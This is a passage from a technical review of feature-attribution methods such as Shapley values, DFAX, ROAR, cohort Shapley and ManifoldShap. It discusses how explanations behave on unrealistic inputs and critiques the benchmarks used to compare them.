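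In a more practical test, Li and Ting used a classifier that predicted the tissue type of 527 cells from breast tumours, based on measurements for 314 genes. They kept the 157 genes that an explanation ranked highest and replaced the others with random values. The prediction stayed the same for 95.64% of cells with DFAX and 79.51% with DLIME. For cancer cells, it changed in 6 cases with DFAX and 44 with DLIME. These percentages measure agreement with the classifier's original predictions, which were right for only 73% of test cells, so they don't show how often the tissue was identified correctly. DLIME was also a weak baseline on this dataset. Li and Ting chose it because it was the best of the other methods overall, but its insertion score here was 0.485, against 0.476 for a random order.

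They also show film reviews in which DFAX picks words such as "compelling" and "bad", while DLIME picks "real" and "humor". The DFAX words express the reviewer's opinion better. But the classifier got about a quarter of the reviews wrong, so it may well have relied on words that no person would choose. If it did, a faithful explanation should look strange. For this reason, Freiesleben and König include the wish for intuitive explanations among the misconceptions they identify. The classifier was also a naive Bayes model, which scores a class by multiplying the densities of the feature values within it. DFAX subtracts densities instead of multiplying them, but it uses very similar quantities, which made this classifier unusually easy for it to explain.

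### Testing on inputs that the definition excludes

The deletion and insertion tests run the classifier on cases that are part real and part noise. Li and Ting exclude such inputs from explanations because the model's behaviour on them is "irrelevant or inapplicable". They address the apparent conflict in a footnote, where they argue that the definition applies to how an explanation is built, and that the tests alter only the test cases, after the explanation is finished.

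That reply shows that Li and Ting don't break their own definition, but it doesn't fix the problem with their evidence. If the model's outputs on noisy inputs are irrelevant, they can't show that DFAX describes the model better than SHAP does. If those outputs are good enough to rank explanations, it's hard to see why they can't also be used to build one. Testing every method with the same noise, which Li and Ting could say makes the comparison fair, can still favour one side of the dispute.

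The bank's approval rule, for example, depends only on declared income, and the applicant is at $(1,1)$. If the deletion test masks declared income first, her average probability of approval falls from 1 to ½. If it masks taxed income first, the probability doesn't fall until declared income is masked too. The test therefore favors an explanation that ranks declared income higher, as marginal Shapley values do, while DFAX ranks the two incomes equally. But the test finds this difference by running the model on inputs such as $(-0.5, 1)$, which never occur. A tester who replaced one income only with values that fit the other would see no change after masking the first income, whichever it was, so she couldn't separate the explanations. In this example, the choice of replacement values decides the test result, just as it decides the Shapley values.

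### Retraining before the test

Researchers knew about this problem long before DFAX. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sara Hooker (not the Hooker of the permutation experiments), Erhan and colleagues measured its size on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Their network classified 76.68% of normal test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. So most of the information was still in the images, and most of the original fall came from showing the network a kind of image it had never seen.

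Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). A tester replaces the pixels that an explanation ranks highest in every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means the explanation was better at finding the informative pixels. They tried 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image collections, which required 540 altered datasets with five networks trained on each.

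Three popular methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation) did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal, though they had seemed to work without retraining. Only methods that combine squared or varying gradients over many noisy copies of an image clearly beat random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar split on small photographs. When pixels were removed in the order given by integrated gradients or either of two other methods, accuracy after retraining didn't fall until 70% of them were gone, while four other methods did find important pixels.

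ROAR stops the unfamiliar images from distorting the result, but it tests a different network from the one the explanation describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that if accuracy still falls after retraining, the original model very probably used the removed pixels. The argument is weaker when accuracy doesn't fall, because the new model may have switched to a duplicate feature, such as taxed income in place of declared income. Hooker and colleagues expect accuracy to drop once all the duplicates are gone, so they test several levels of removal. *GANMEX* (2020) reasonably concludes that ROAR reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about a particular model.

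Even the demonstration that Hooker and colleagues use to justify retraining can be read in two ways. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried any signal about the answer, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the useless features had mattered. With retraining, it held until they began removing the four informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining gave the wrong result. However, all 16 features in their data also share a random disturbance about ten times as strong as the signal, and a linear model fitted to such data uses the twelve "useless" features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the fitted model depended on those features, while ROAR, the test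 with retraining, showed that a new model could manage without them.

### What people expect a score to mean

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject part of ROAR's rationale. They point out that when a single trained model's confidence falls after features are replaced, the replacement clearly caused the fall. A model trained on such inputs might have answered differently, but it would have been a different model. This is also a strong argument for explaining a model over its whole input space.

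Hase and colleagues nevertheless object to off-distribution inputs because, they argue, these inputs mislead people. They suggest that a person who reads an importance score expects it to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a network learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and an analyst explains it by replacing each word with a special "mask" symbol. Every explanation then depends on the network's output for the mask, which was not in its training data. That output depends largely on the network's design and the random numbers its training started from. Hase and colleagues call such explanations *socially misaligned* because they convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. They also apply the argument to tests.

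The argument depends on what people expect, and Hase and colleagues only suggest what a typical reader expects. A score that includes the effect of the network's starting numbers doesn't mislead someone who wants to know what the network computes, whatever the cause. But the argument explains why an accurate statement about a model can still mislead the person who receives it.

They propose changing the model by adding to its training data a copy of each text with the same label but most of its words masked, so that masked texts are no longer outside the training distribution. This *counterfactual training* lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked texts. It works only if whoever deploys the model uses the retrained version, since otherwise the explanation again describes a model other than the deployed one.

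Retraining also allowed Hase and colleagues to see how far unfamiliar inputs distort tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they searched for the words whose removal most reduced a model's confidence. Removing the best set found by random guessing lowered confidence by 56 points on average in ordinary models and by 32 in the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues conclude that these scores are easier to raise when the inputs are unfamiliar, because some set of words will send the model's confidence to 0 or 1. Picking the best random guess also beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons on a test that keeps only the chosen words, so a method can do well on such tests just by searching for a high score.

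The ranking of methods can change too. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues compared LIME with Anchors, a method that looks for words which almost always preserve the prediction. Keeping only the words chosen by Anchors lowered ordinary models' confidence by 12 points, compared with 20 for LIME. In the retrained models, the drop was 31 points for Anchors and 27 for LIME. Li and Ting's classifiers had no such training, so their ranking could shift too. DFAX's lead is large enough that it might well survive, as the lead of Hase and colleagues' best search method did, but the published scores are not enough to tell.

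### From worse than random to best

Later researchers have mostly tried to fix retraining tests. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes several successors to ROAR, prompted by problems with replacing pixels by one fixed value. One of them, Eval-X, trains a separate network on masked inputs and uses it to evaluate explanations. Hase and colleagues object that this network may not behave like the one being explained.

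Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced ROAR's worst result on three image collections. With 90% of the pixels removed, plain gradients, a smoothed version and integrated gradients all did worse than random. The researchers attribute this to ROAR removing the highest-scoring pixels first, which leaves pixels with strongly negative scores in the image. A negative score can mean that a pixel is evidence for another class, and such a pixel is often informative. In a photograph of a kite, parts of the kite had negative scores and stayed in the image, and a retrained network can learn to recognise kites from them.

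Their alternative keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest. It also retrains only the last layer of the network, which leaves most of the explained model intact and is about a hundred times faster than full retraining. They compared the model's accuracy after keeping the top-ranked pixels with its accuracy after removing them, over a range of removal levels. The larger the gap, the better the method separates important pixels from unimportant ones. Integrated gradients, which ROAR had placed below random, was the best of the three methods, with gaps of 72, 20 and 22 on the three collections, compared with 26, −1 and 0 for plain gradients.

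The point about negative scores is convincing, but the new ranking calls for some caution. Cai and colleagues expected, on theoretical grounds, that integrated gradients would win, and they treat its win as support for their test. But they also fill the removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses for comparison, which gives that method an advantage. On a different type of network trained on ImageNet, the gap for integrated gradients was only 3. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels, with full retraining, and found that the test barely distinguished between methods.

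Cai and colleagues say the reversal occurs partly because the two tests measure different things. ROAR checks whether an explanation finds *all* the features relevant to the task, while their own test checks whether it finds features that influence the model's decisions. Both are reasonable things to want from an explanation. So a benchmark can't settle what feature attribution should mean, because its designer has to decide that before building it.

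### Which purposes are "most" purposes?

Li and Ting claim that the wide scope has limited practical use. They support this by citing Freiesleben and König for the statement that most real-world purposes concern the distribution on which a model "was trained and qualified to operate". The claim doesn't follow from Li and Ting's definition or experiments.

Freiesleben and König's own claim is weaker, since they only *believe* that this holds for most purposes and allow for exceptions such as debugging. Li and Ting also drop the word "putatively" and treat being trained on a distribution and being qualified for it as one condition. Freiesleben and König reject the idea that a single explanation technique could suit every purpose, which makes them awkward to cite in support of a general definition.

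Li and Ting cite another paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, to show that the wider objective exists. In it, Chen and colleagues call being true to the model "the best choice for most applications of explainable AI". By this they mean using the marginal rule, which Li and Ting reject. The two papers Li and Ting rely on therefore make opposite claims about most uses of explanations, and neither includes a count of uses.

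Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct to be usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. Li and Ting's definition is compatible with this view, since its opening words limit it to cases "when the objective is to understand the model's logic on its operational data distribution". With that condition, it is a sensible but vague rule for people who have that objective. But in their conclusion, Li and Ting drop the condition and recommend the definition as a guideline for designing and evaluating any feature attribution method. A fraud investigator doesn't share the objective, and the definition gives her no reason to adopt it.

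## How can an explanation be kept to realistic inputs?

DFAX scores features without creating new inputs, but it scores them one at a time and so misses features that matter only in combination. Other methods keep the Shapley formula and change the value function. Some estimate which feature values occur together, while others use only people in the data, discard unrealistic hybrids, or multiply each output by the probability of its input.

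### Estimating which values occur together

The conditional rule needs a separate distribution of the unknown features for every set of known ones. In 2021, Aas, Jullum and Løland proposed three ways to estimate these distributions.

Their Gaussian estimator assumes that all the features together follow a normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$. The unknown features then also follow a normal distribution, whose mean is

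$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S).$$

In the example with correlation 0.8, learning that $x_2 = 1$ moves the mean of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.8 and shrinks its standard deviation from 1 to 0.6. Drawing from this distribution is quick, but many real features are far from normally distributed. For a 22-year-old, the estimator could easily draw a negative number of years of work experience.

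The copula estimator keeps each feature's actual distribution and assumes normality only for how the features depend on each other. It converts each value to its rank in the data and each rank to the matching point on a normal curve, draws the unknown features on that scale, and converts them back. This prevents impossible values such as negative years of work. But normal dependence gives every combination of values some probability, so a 22-year-old with thirty years of work is very rare but still possible.

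The empirical estimator fills in the unknown features with values from past applicants who resemble the applicant being explained on the known features. If only her age is known, her years in work might come from a 23-year-old. The result still combines two people, but it is much more realistic than a combination with a 58-year-old. The estimator works less well when several known features have unusual values, because hardly any past applicants resemble her.

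Frye and colleagues developed two methods for larger and more complex data. One trains a generative neural network to fill in hidden features plausibly, and the analyst runs the model on the completed inputs. The other trains a second network $g_\theta$, called a *surrogate*, to guess the model's output from the known features alone. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - g_\theta(X_S))^2\bigr]$$

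over real cases $X$ and randomly chosen sets $S$. The best guess under squared error is the conditional mean, so a perfect surrogate would return $v(S)$ directly.

This training runs the explained model only on real cases, so the model's extrapolations can't affect the scores. They can with a generator, because the model has to run on whatever completions the generator produces. However, each model needs its own surrogate, while one generator can be used for every model with the same features. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* calls training a surrogate even more difficult than training the original model, because the surrogate has to handle every possible set of missing features.

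A surrogate can extrapolate badly too. In *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) added a column of random noise to bicycle rental records and to census data. The noise was usually near 0, but for one case in a thousand it was near 10. The training sets had about 15,000 and 33,000 cases, so a surrogate was trained on only about 15 or 33 of these unusual values. For cases with noise near 10, its explanations gave the noise high importance, although the column was unrelated to everything else.

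### A pretrained network for tables

Fitting a separate regression for each set of known features is usually more accurate than fitting a single surrogate, but it takes a long time because 14 features have 16,384 subsets. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* proposes using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. Given a new table, TabPFN can predict one column from the others without further training. To estimate $v(S)$, the analyst supplies only the columns in $S$, with the explained model's predictions as the column to predict.

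On real data, nobody knows the true conditional values, so the researchers averaged the squared difference between each prediction and the estimated $v(S)$ over test cases and sets of features. Even a perfect estimate scores above zero, because a few features rarely determine the prediction. This minimum is the same for every method, so the difference between two methods' scores reflects the difference in their squared errors when estimating $v(S)$. The table gives some of the scores, where lower is better.

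| Method | Abalone (7 features) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Census income (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal rule | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Generative network | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| TabPFN, separate tables | 1.136 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |
| TabPFN, one table with missing columns | 5.960 | 0.404 | 0.237 | 0.072 |

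TabPFN did best on abalone and diabetes, where the explained models were smooth functions. On a version of the abalone data with eight features, it beat the generative network by 3.3% and cut the run time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes. The time comparison favors TabPFN because it ran on a graphics processor, while the older methods ran on an ordinary one. For the census model, TabPFN took three days, while the most accurate method took 35 days. A faster setting took about 11 hours with nearly the same accuracy, which is still a long time to explain predictions for 162 people.

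According to the abstract, TabPFN is "only marginally worse" where it isn't the best method. The wine results don't support this. The explained model was a random forest, whose output changes in steps, and TabPFN's score was nearly twice that of the separate forests. Four of the six versions of TabPFN that the researchers tried on separate tables scored between 0.142 and 0.145, barely better than the marginal rule, which ignores dependence.

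The last row of the table shows the results when TabPFN received one complete data table and had to treat the unknown features as missing when it made its predictions. On three of the four datasets, it did much worse than the marginal rule. The researchers suspect that TabPFN's training tables rarely had whole columns missing. If so, the method failed because it gave TabPFN the kind of unfamiliar inputs it was meant to keep from the model being explained.

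In simulations with eight normally distributed features, estimators that assumed a normal distribution were the most accurate. They became notably less accurate when the features followed a different distribution. An analyst with real data doesn't know whether the normal assumption holds.

### Confidence intervals

All these methods return a score without a margin of error. Gnasso proposes confidence intervals for the conditional rule, though only for a feature's importance across the population. His value function measures how well the known features predict the model's output:

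$$V(S) = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - v(S))^2\bigr].$$

The Shapley formula then divides the improvement among the features. Suppose $f = 2x_1 + x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.8 and $x_3$ is independent of both. Knowing $x_2$ removes 64% of the variance of $2x_1$, or 2.56 out of 4. This helps only if $x_2$ becomes known before $x_1$, which happens in half of all orders, so the importance of $x_2$ is 1.28. Under the marginal version of the measure, its importance is 0 because the model doesn't use it.

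Gnasso estimates $v(S)$ by averaging random completions. Squaring the error of this average makes the error look too large, because the square includes some of the random variation in the completions. He instead splits the completions into two independent batches and multiplies the error of one by the error of the other. The interval is the average of these products over all cases, plus or minus about two standard errors.

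A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With 500 cases and independent features, Gnasso's intervals contained it in 91% to 96% of simulations. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the intervals contained the true value in only 73% of simulations for one and 68% for the other. More data didn't help, because the standard errors were too small. So the intervals are least reliable for strongly correlated features, where the choice between the marginal and the conditional rule matters most. Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for a group of such features, or using a bootstrap, which estimates the margin of error by resampling the data.

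The intervals also depend on the form of dependence that the estimator assumes. Gnasso generated two features that were strongly related at low values but less so at high ones, and fitted a copula that couldn't represent this pattern. Coverage for these features fell to 80% and 88%. He proves that the resulting error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(C^\star \,\|\, C^\dagger)},$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the true dependence $C^\star$ is from the closest one the estimator can represent, $C^\dagger$. The bound shows that a better-suited estimator has a smaller possible error, but an analyst can't compute it without knowing the true dependence. The work is a preprint by a single researcher, and it doesn't provide an interval for a rejected applicant's own scores.

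### Using only people in the data

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023) argue in *Variable importance without impossible data* that users can't trust an explanation of a decision if it relies on impossible inputs. Their examples of such inputs include people who graduated from high school before they were born. Their method, *cohort Shapley*, never combines values from different people.

The analyst first decides, for each feature, which values count as similar to the applicant's. For age, she might accept anyone within two years. Let $C_S$ be the cohort of people in the data who are similar to the applicant on every feature in $S$. The value function is their average prediction,

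$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|C_S|}\sum_{i \in C_S} f(x_i).$$

When no features are known, the cohort is everyone in the data. Each additional feature narrows it, and a feature's score reflects how the average prediction changes as the cohort gets smaller. The applicant always belongs to her own cohort, so it is never empty.

Mase and colleagues illustrate the problem of impossible inputs with three yes-or-no features. Seven of the eight combinations occur once each, and $(1,1,0)$ is impossible. One of their models, $f = x_1x_2(1-x_3)$, returns 1 for the impossible combination and 0 for all the others. The case to explain is $(0,0,0)$. The model predicts 0 for everyone in the data, so every cohort averages 0 and cohort Shapley gives all three features a score of 0. The marginal rule, however, creates the impossible combination when it keeps $x_3 = 0$ and takes the other two values from the person at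 $(1,1,1)$, so it gives $x_3$ a score of 1/21 and the other two features −1/42 each.

Cohort Shapley needs only a table of cases and predictions, so people who can't run the model can still use it. Mase and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, using its predictions without access to the algorithm. They could also replace the predictions with the prediction errors to see which features are associated with over- or underestimated risk.

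COMPAS did not use race as an input, but cohort Shapley can still measure how important race was to a defendant's prediction. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that giving credit to unused features is controversial, but they consider it desirable here because race may be associated with features the algorithm uses. Anyone who disagrees can leave race out of the list of features. Like conditional scores, cohort Shapley scores don't show which input was responsible, and they can't be used to distinguish between the bank's models $f_A$, $f_B$ and $f_C$.

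In the example with the mortgage and the car loan, where DFAX gave both features 0, cohort Shapley gives each of them ¼.

The main difficulty is deciding which cases count as similar. Requiring exact matches causes the same problem here as it did for Sundararajan and Najmi's conditional values. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the model is $f = 10x_2$, and only one of 100 cases, $(5,1)$, has $x_1$ near 5. Matching on $x_1 = 5$ therefore leaves only that case in the cohort, and $x_1$ gets a score of about 5, half the credit, even though the model doesn't use it.

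A looser definition of similarity gives larger cohorts, but they include people who are less like the applicant. Even the cohort of people similar to the applicant on every feature may then include people with different predictions. In that case, the scores add up to the difference between this cohort's average prediction and the overall average, so they no longer exactly explain the applicant's own prediction.

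Mase and colleagues compute confidence intervals with a *Bayesian bootstrap*, which repeatedly gives the people in the data random weights and recalculates the scores. The intervals show how much the scores depend on who was in the sample, but they can't show that a cohort of one is unreliable, because the average of a single prediction is the same whatever its weight.

### Discarding unrealistic hybrids

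*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a simpler change to the marginal rule, called ManifoldShap. The analyst chooses a region $Z$ of the input space that she considers realistic. She then generates hybrid inputs in the usual way, discards those outside $Z$ and averages the model's outputs on the rest:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\bigr].$$

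To choose $Z$, she can estimate the density of the data and keep the densest region that contains, say, 99.9% of the population. She can also train a classifier to distinguish real cases from altered ones. Either way, she only has to decide whether each hybrid is in $Z$, which avoids estimating thousands of conditional distributions.

Two small examples show how ManifoldShap relates to the other rules. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be yes-or-no features, each equal to 1 for half the population. The model is $f = x_1$ and the input to explain is $(1,1)$. In the first population, the two features are always equal. In the second, 1% of people are $(0,1)$, another 1% are $(1,0)$, and the rest have equal values. For each population, let $Z$ contain every combination that occurs.

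| Rule | Features always equal | Features differ for 2% of people |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Conditional | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.26, 0.24) |
| ManifoldShap | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0) |

When only $x_2 = 1$ is known, the marginal rule creates $(0,1)$ half the time and $(1,1)$ the other half. In the first population, ManifoldShap discards $(0,1)$, so $v(S)$ is 1 and the scores match the conditional ones. In the second population, $(0,1)$ is possible, so ManifoldShap keeps it and the scores match the marginal ones.

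The conditional scores hardly differ between the two populations. The ManifoldShap scores change completely, because $Z$ either includes or excludes a combination regardless of how common it is. The constraints in logic-based explanation have the same limitation. If the analyst raised her threshold slightly and excluded the two rare combinations, the ManifoldShap scores for the second population would return to (0.25, 0.25). Mase and colleagues object that there is no reliable way to determine exactly where a distribution ends, and in this example the scores depend on where the analyst draws that boundary.

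ManifoldShap also wouldn't correct the negative treatment score in Frye and colleagues' example if $Z$ included the unusual patients, who do exist.

In return, ManifoldShap guarantees that if two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $Z$, their values $v(S)$ also differ by at most $\delta$, however much the models differ elsewhere. This holds because $v(S)$ is an average of outputs inside $Z$. The paper also shows that, among rules that average the model's outputs and have this guarantee, none draws its inputs from a distribution closer to the marginal rule's than ManifoldShap does.

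It also shows that conditional values lack the guarantee, but this is less serious than it sounds. The proof changes the model by adding an arbitrarily large number to its output outside $Z$. If $Z$ covers 99.9% of applicants, the remaining 0.1% are still real people, and conditional values change because the model now treats them differently. ManifoldShap values stay the same. ManifoldShap also can't explain those people's predictions, because it is defined only for cases inside $Z$.

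Some of the Shapley axioms now hold only under extra conditions. In the first population above, $x_2$ gets 0.25 for a model that ignores it, which violates the Dummy axiom. The paper proves that the axiom still holds if $Z$ is a box (it limits each feature separately) and practically everyone's value for the ignored feature lies within the limits. But a box that allows an age of 22 and thirty years of work also allows a 22-year-old with thirty years of work, so it doesn't exclude impossible combinations of ordinary values. Symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable features get equal scores, holds only if $Z$ treats those features alike. The scores still sum to the prediction minus an average prediction, but that average is now taken only over inputs inside $Z$.

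The paper defends violating the Dummy axiom by arguing that another model could agree with this one everywhere in $Z$ and still depend on the feature that this one ignores. Like the similar defence of conditional values, this argument will persuade only those who already think that the formula's behaviour outside $Z$ doesn't matter.

### How ManifoldShap did in tests

In one simulation, the model was $f = x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.85. The marginal rule ranked $x_1$ first for all 500 cases. ManifoldShap ranked the unused $x_2$ first for 4% of cases, and the conditional rule did so for more than 30%. The researchers then added $5x_2$ to the output outside a region containing 99.9% of the data, which had practically no effect on real predictions. After this change, the marginal rule ranked $x_2$ first for more than half of the cases, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

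A second test used records of 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data. The researchers' classifier used only race for inputs inside $Z$, and outside $Z$ it used two made-up columns that partly copied race. The marginal and conditional rules each ranked a made-up column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked a made-up column first.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the same region was used to alter each model and to compute its ManifoldShap scores. A bank that wanted to hide its use of race wouldn't tell an auditor where it had altered its model. If part of the altered area lay inside the auditor's region, the made-up columns could get credit again. The tests also treat the unaltered model's marginal scores as correct, so the conditional rule is marked down whenever it credits a feature for being informative.

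Other simulations show how much the result depends on the region. When the correlation rose to 0.99, the realistic region became very narrow and ManifoldShap behaved much like the conditional rule. In another example, where the region covered only 80% of the data, the scores for an unused feature were no longer concentrated around zero. Even with two independent features and a region covering 99.9% of the data, ManifoldShap ranked an unused feature first in a few cases (under 2%), because discarding some combinations of values makes independent features slightly dependent.

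### Weighting outputs by their probability

Instead of discarding unlikely inputs, an analyst can reduce their influence gradually. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, started from a list of axioms. These require a value function to respect both the model and the data distribution, and to be robust against changes to the model where data are scarce. They proved that only one value function satisfies all of them. It uses a single baseline $b$ and multiplies each output by the density of its input:

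$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, b_{\bar S}).$$

They call the result Joint Baseline Shapley.

The value function multiplies the model's output by the density to meet the robustness requirement. Suppose two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ satisfy $|f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\,p(x) \le \delta$ for every input $x$, so they can differ a lot only where the density is low. The axiom requires their values $v(S)$ to differ by at most a fixed multiple of $\delta$. With this value function, the difference equals the left side of the inequality, so it can't exceed $\delta$. If an input is impossible, $p$ is 0 and the model's output there has no effect.

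However, an impossible input still counts as if the model had returned 0 for it, and this can produce strange scores. Suppose that 75% of people are $(0,0)$, 25% are $(1,1)$, and the model returns 1 for everyone. The case to explain is $(1,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0)$. The value is 0.75 with no features known, 0 with either one known, and 0.25 with both. Each feature therefore gets

$$\tfrac12(0-0.75) + \tfrac12(0.25-0) = -0.25,$$

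although the model is constant and neither feature could affect it. The negative scores only reflect that the explained case is rarer than the baseline.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* makes the same objection with a continuous example. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal features and $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$, then

$$f(x)\,p(x) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp(-x_2^2/2).$$

The model depends only on $x_1$, but the product depends only on $x_2$. A version of the rule that averages over many baselines gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ all the credit. This criticism comes from the paper that introduced a competing method, but the algebra is easy to check, and it seems to rule out reading these scores as an explanation of the prediction. Yeh and colleagues' proof shows what follows from their axioms, but these examples are a reason to doubt that the axioms describe what people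 want.

### How much error a poor estimate adds

Any method that estimates the data distribution replaces one source of error with another. Zhao and colleagues divide the error of an estimated conditional score into *observation bias*, which comes from having too few cases, and *structural bias*, which comes from wrong assumptions and remains no matter how many cases there are. Flexible estimators tend to have more observation bias, and simple ones more structural bias. They see the marginal rule as a very simple estimator of the conditional one.

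They split the marginal rule's structural error further, into the effect of off-distribution inputs and the effect of giving realistic inputs the wrong weight. In the earlier example, the model returns 10 at the impossible input $(0,1)$ and 1 at the real input $(1,1)$. When only $x_2 = 1$ is known, the marginal value is 5.5 and the conditional value is 1. The impossible input adds $\tfrac12 \times 10 = 5$ to the error. The real input gets a weight of one half instead of 1, which subtracts 0.5, so the total error is 4.5.

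Suppose the analyst uses a generator that usually produces $(1,1)$ but creates $(0,1)$ 5% of the time. Her value is 1.45, so the error is a tenth of the marginal rule's. But the score for $x_1$ is 0.025, when it should be 0.25. If the generator made this mistake 6% of the time, the score would be negative. If the model returned 1,000 at $(0,1)$ instead of 10, one mistake in a thousand would change the score from 0.25 to about −0.25. When the conditional distribution is estimated, the extrapolation error is therefore proportional to how often the estimator goes wrong, and it may still be too large if the model gives extreme outputs away from the data. A surrogate avoids this problem because the model runs only on real cases, but the surrogate can be inaccurate in other ways.

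Zhao and colleagues also estimated how often different rules produce hybrids outside the data distribution. They trained a classifier to distinguish real cases from random ones and counted a hybrid as outside the distribution if it scored below 0.3.

| How the rule fills in unknown features | Bicycle rentals | Census |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal: all from one other case | 54% | 45% |
| From a single baseline | 67% | 76% |
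| Each separately from its own distribution | 76% | 69% |
| Each uniformly from its range | 87% | 90% |

The percentages depend on the classifier and the threshold, and they don't measure how wrong the model is on the hybrids. A linear model might extrapolate sensibly to all of them. Still, this classifier classified about half of the inputs behind an ordinary marginal score as unrealistic, so extrapolation could affect such a score substantially.

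However, the surrogate needed far more data than the marginal rule. Zhao and colleagues found that scores from the marginal rule were stable by 1,000 cases. On the census data, scores from a surrogate trained on 10,000 cases still differed much more from those of one trained on the full set. The surrogate also gave different scores to hours worked per week and minutes worked per week, which contain identical information. The marginal scores were more stable, but they gave all the credit to hours, so they were wrong as estimates of the conditional values.

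ManifoldShap doesn't need as accurate a density estimate, because it uses the estimate only to determine whether an input is inside the region. In a simulation with 50 features, it ranked the correct feature first in 78.5% to 80.2% of cases with density estimates of very different quality, and in 81.0% with the true density. Estimating the density therefore added little error here, but the top-ranked feature was wrong in nearly a fifth of cases even with the true density.

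The TabPFN comparison gives the best indication of which error is larger in practice. The seven abalone features have an average correlation of 0.89. For that dataset, the marginal rule had an error score of 8.679, while every conditional estimator in the table scored between 1.1 and 1.3, except the one with missing columns. Even a crude estimate of the dependence was far better than none. The wine features have an average correlation of only 0.20, and separate linear regressions scored 0.146, slightly worse than the marginal rule's 0.145, while the separate forests halved the error score.

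These scores measure error against the conditional value, so they are no reason to reject the marginal rule for someone who wants to know how the formula uses its inputs. They also don't show how much of the marginal rule's error comes from extrapolation and how much from the wrong weights. But an analyst who has chosen the conditional rule can compute them from her own test cases and the model's predictions. If her estimator scores no better than the marginal rule, as happened with some versions of TabPFN on the wine data, she has no evidence that it captures the dependence between her features.

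## Does the right scope depend on what the explanation is for?

An analyst has to decide whether she wants conditional values before she checks how well she has estimated them. Chen and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that this choice depends on the application. They recommend marginal values ("true to the model") for understanding a particular model and conditional values ("true to the data") for learning about the world through a model.

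Their evidence comes from linear models, where the difference between the rules is easy to see. In such a model, a feature with weight $\beta_i$ and mean $\mu_i$ has the marginal score

$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i),$$

whatever the correlations. Suppose the model is $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, the features are standard normal, and the case to explain is $(1,1,1)$. The marginal scores are $(1,2,3)$. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.99 and $x_1$ is independent of both, the conditional scores are about $(1, 2.5, 2.5)$, because each of the two correlated features reveals nearly everything about the other.

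### Mortality, loans and genes

In their first study, Chen and colleagues used health survey data on 25,535 people to fit a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not from body mass index. Body mass index had a marginal score of zero but a non-zero conditional score, and including it among the scored features made the others look less important under the conditional rule. There was no correct answer to compare with, so the study illustrates the difference between the rules without favouring either. It also shows that a faithful description of a model can be a poor guide to health, since higher blood pressure lowered the predicted risk of death in this model.

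The second study used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. A logistic regression predicted whether a borrower would default. For each borrower, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, one at a time, starting with the one that had raised the predicted risk most. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

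For the third study, they used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with a form of leukaemia. They picked 40 genes at random, added up their activity plus some noise, and treated the total as the patient's response to a drug, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal one at every position in the list, and both did better than a random order.

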